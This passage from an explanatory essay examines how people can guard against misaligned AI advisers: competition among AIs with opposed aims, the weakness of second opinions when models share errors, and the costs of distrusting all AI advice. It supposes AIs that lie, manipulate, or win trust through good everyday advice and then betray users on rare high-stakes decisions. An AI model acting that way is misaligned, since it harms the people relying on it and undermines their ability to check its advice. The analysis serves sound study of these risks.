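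| Payoff of the AI sponsored by A's maker | 7 | 6 |
| Payoff of the AI sponsored by B's maker | 5 | 8 |
| Average of the two AIs' payoffs | 6 | 7 |

The average is 1 point above the patient's benefit for both drugs, so the better drug still has the higher average, even though the first AI prefers the other one. If A's maker sponsored both AIs, each would prefer drug A, and no weighting could put drug B first.

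Collina and colleagues prove that under this condition, if an aligned adviser could have led the user to the best action, she will also find it in every equilibrium among misaligned advisers. The proof assumes that each developer commits in advance to a rule for how its AI will continue any conversation, and that the user knows all these rules. Collina and colleagues compare this commitment to releasing an AI with fixed weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. But a real user can know that an AI's weights are fixed without knowing what it will say in every situation.

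In another version of the model, closer to how people choose products, the user evaluates each AI and then uses only the one that serves her best. Competition among the AIs again gives her nearly the result she would get from an aligned AI, but only if her evaluation reflects all the cases in which she will later rely on the AI. If it leaves out rare, high-stakes decisions, an AI could get her to choose it by giving good everyday advice and then betray her on those decisions.

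Collina and colleagues tested whether the main condition is realistic by giving a language model up to 100 rephrasings of the same instructions and having each version judge ethical scenarios or films. A weighted combination of the versions came much closer to the original judgements than the best single version did. They found something similar when they combined language models' opinions to approximate people's survey answers. But the rephrasings were all attempts to express the same instructions, so their errors could partly cancel, whereas errors that all the available models share would remain.

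Shared errors greatly reduce the value of a second opinion. Suppose the shop owner consults two AIs, thinks each has a 90% chance of being aligned, and signs only if both say "good". If their faults are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are misaligned, and she can justify risking up to 100 times the gain. If they run on the same model, the limit is 10 times the gain, the same as with one AI. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that they run on the same model, the limit is about 36 times. If there is a 2% chance that every available model has the same bias towards signing, she can't justify risking more than 50 times the gain, however many AIs she consults.

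Companies that use similar data and training methods could unintentionally give their models similar biases. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, worries that persuasive AI may let a few powerful actors dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the arguments people draw on when discussing important issues. If so, a user who asked several AIs might get much the same selection of arguments from each.

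Even AIs with opposed aims may not correct each other. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* points out that one AI may be unable to catch another's lie. For example, the politician's second AI might have no information about whether his adviser was disloyal. If two AIs do contradict each other about a lease, the owner learns that at least one is wrong, but she still has to work out which.

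### Distrusting all AI advice

The simplest protection is to ignore every AI. People can do this without knowing any system's bias, and a misaligned AI can't get around it by hiding its aims or waiting for a better opportunity. However, people who ignore every AI also miss the good advice that some would have given them.

Whether the protection is worth the cost depends on the decision. Suppose, as before, that a good lease is worth £10,000, half of all leases are good and the AI is 90% likely to be aligned. Someone who ignores the AI turns down every lease, and so gains and loses nothing.

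| Possible loss on a bad lease | Average result of following the AI |
|---|---|
| £10,000 | £4,500 gain |
| £80,000 | £1,000 gain |
| £200,000 | £5,000 loss |
| £1,000,000 | £45,000 loss |

Ignoring the AI is a good rule for the last two rows, but a person would lose a lot by following it in the first. Most questions that people ask an AI are probably more like the first row, because a bad recipe or a dull film does little harm. A person could therefore get most of the rule's protection by ignoring AI only when a mistake would be disastrous. This fits Herrmann's view that imperfect alignment can be good enough for some kinds of decision but not others. However, the person has to recognise which decisions could be disastrous, and she may be relying on an AI to tell her how much she could lose.

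She also has to recognise which advice comes from AI. Readers often take AI-written text for human writing, and colleagues may repeat an AI's reasoning as their own. To be safe, she would have to distrust persuasive arguments in general. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that this kind of doubt may become justified. It predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than people without becoming reliably truthful. Convincing AI-generated arguments would then be common enough to undermine people's justification for beliefs they had formed through argument.

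Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. An undercutting defeater removes the reason for holding a belief without showing that the belief is false. For example, someone who sees a wall that looks red and then learns that a red light is shining on it no longer has much reason to think the wall is red, though it may be.

Suppose people can find a convincing argument for 80% of true claims but only 20% of false ones. If a claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand, a convincing argument for it raises the odds that it is true to 4 to 1. If AI then makes it possible to argue just as convincingly for 80% of false claims, the odds fall back to even, and the argument is no longer evidence. A reader who can't tell where arguments come from would have to discount honest human ones as well. She could still rely on arguments whose steps she can check, such as a mathematical proof.

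The paper also warns that highly persuasive AI could encourage motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusions they already wanted. People who can dismiss any argument as possible manipulation may do so mainly when they dislike its conclusion.

General distrust of AI could weaken the other safeguards. Developers increasingly use AI to look for hidden objectives, and some of the warnings that helped people resist a manipulative chatbot came from a second AI. Someone who ignored all AI advice would ignore those warnings too.
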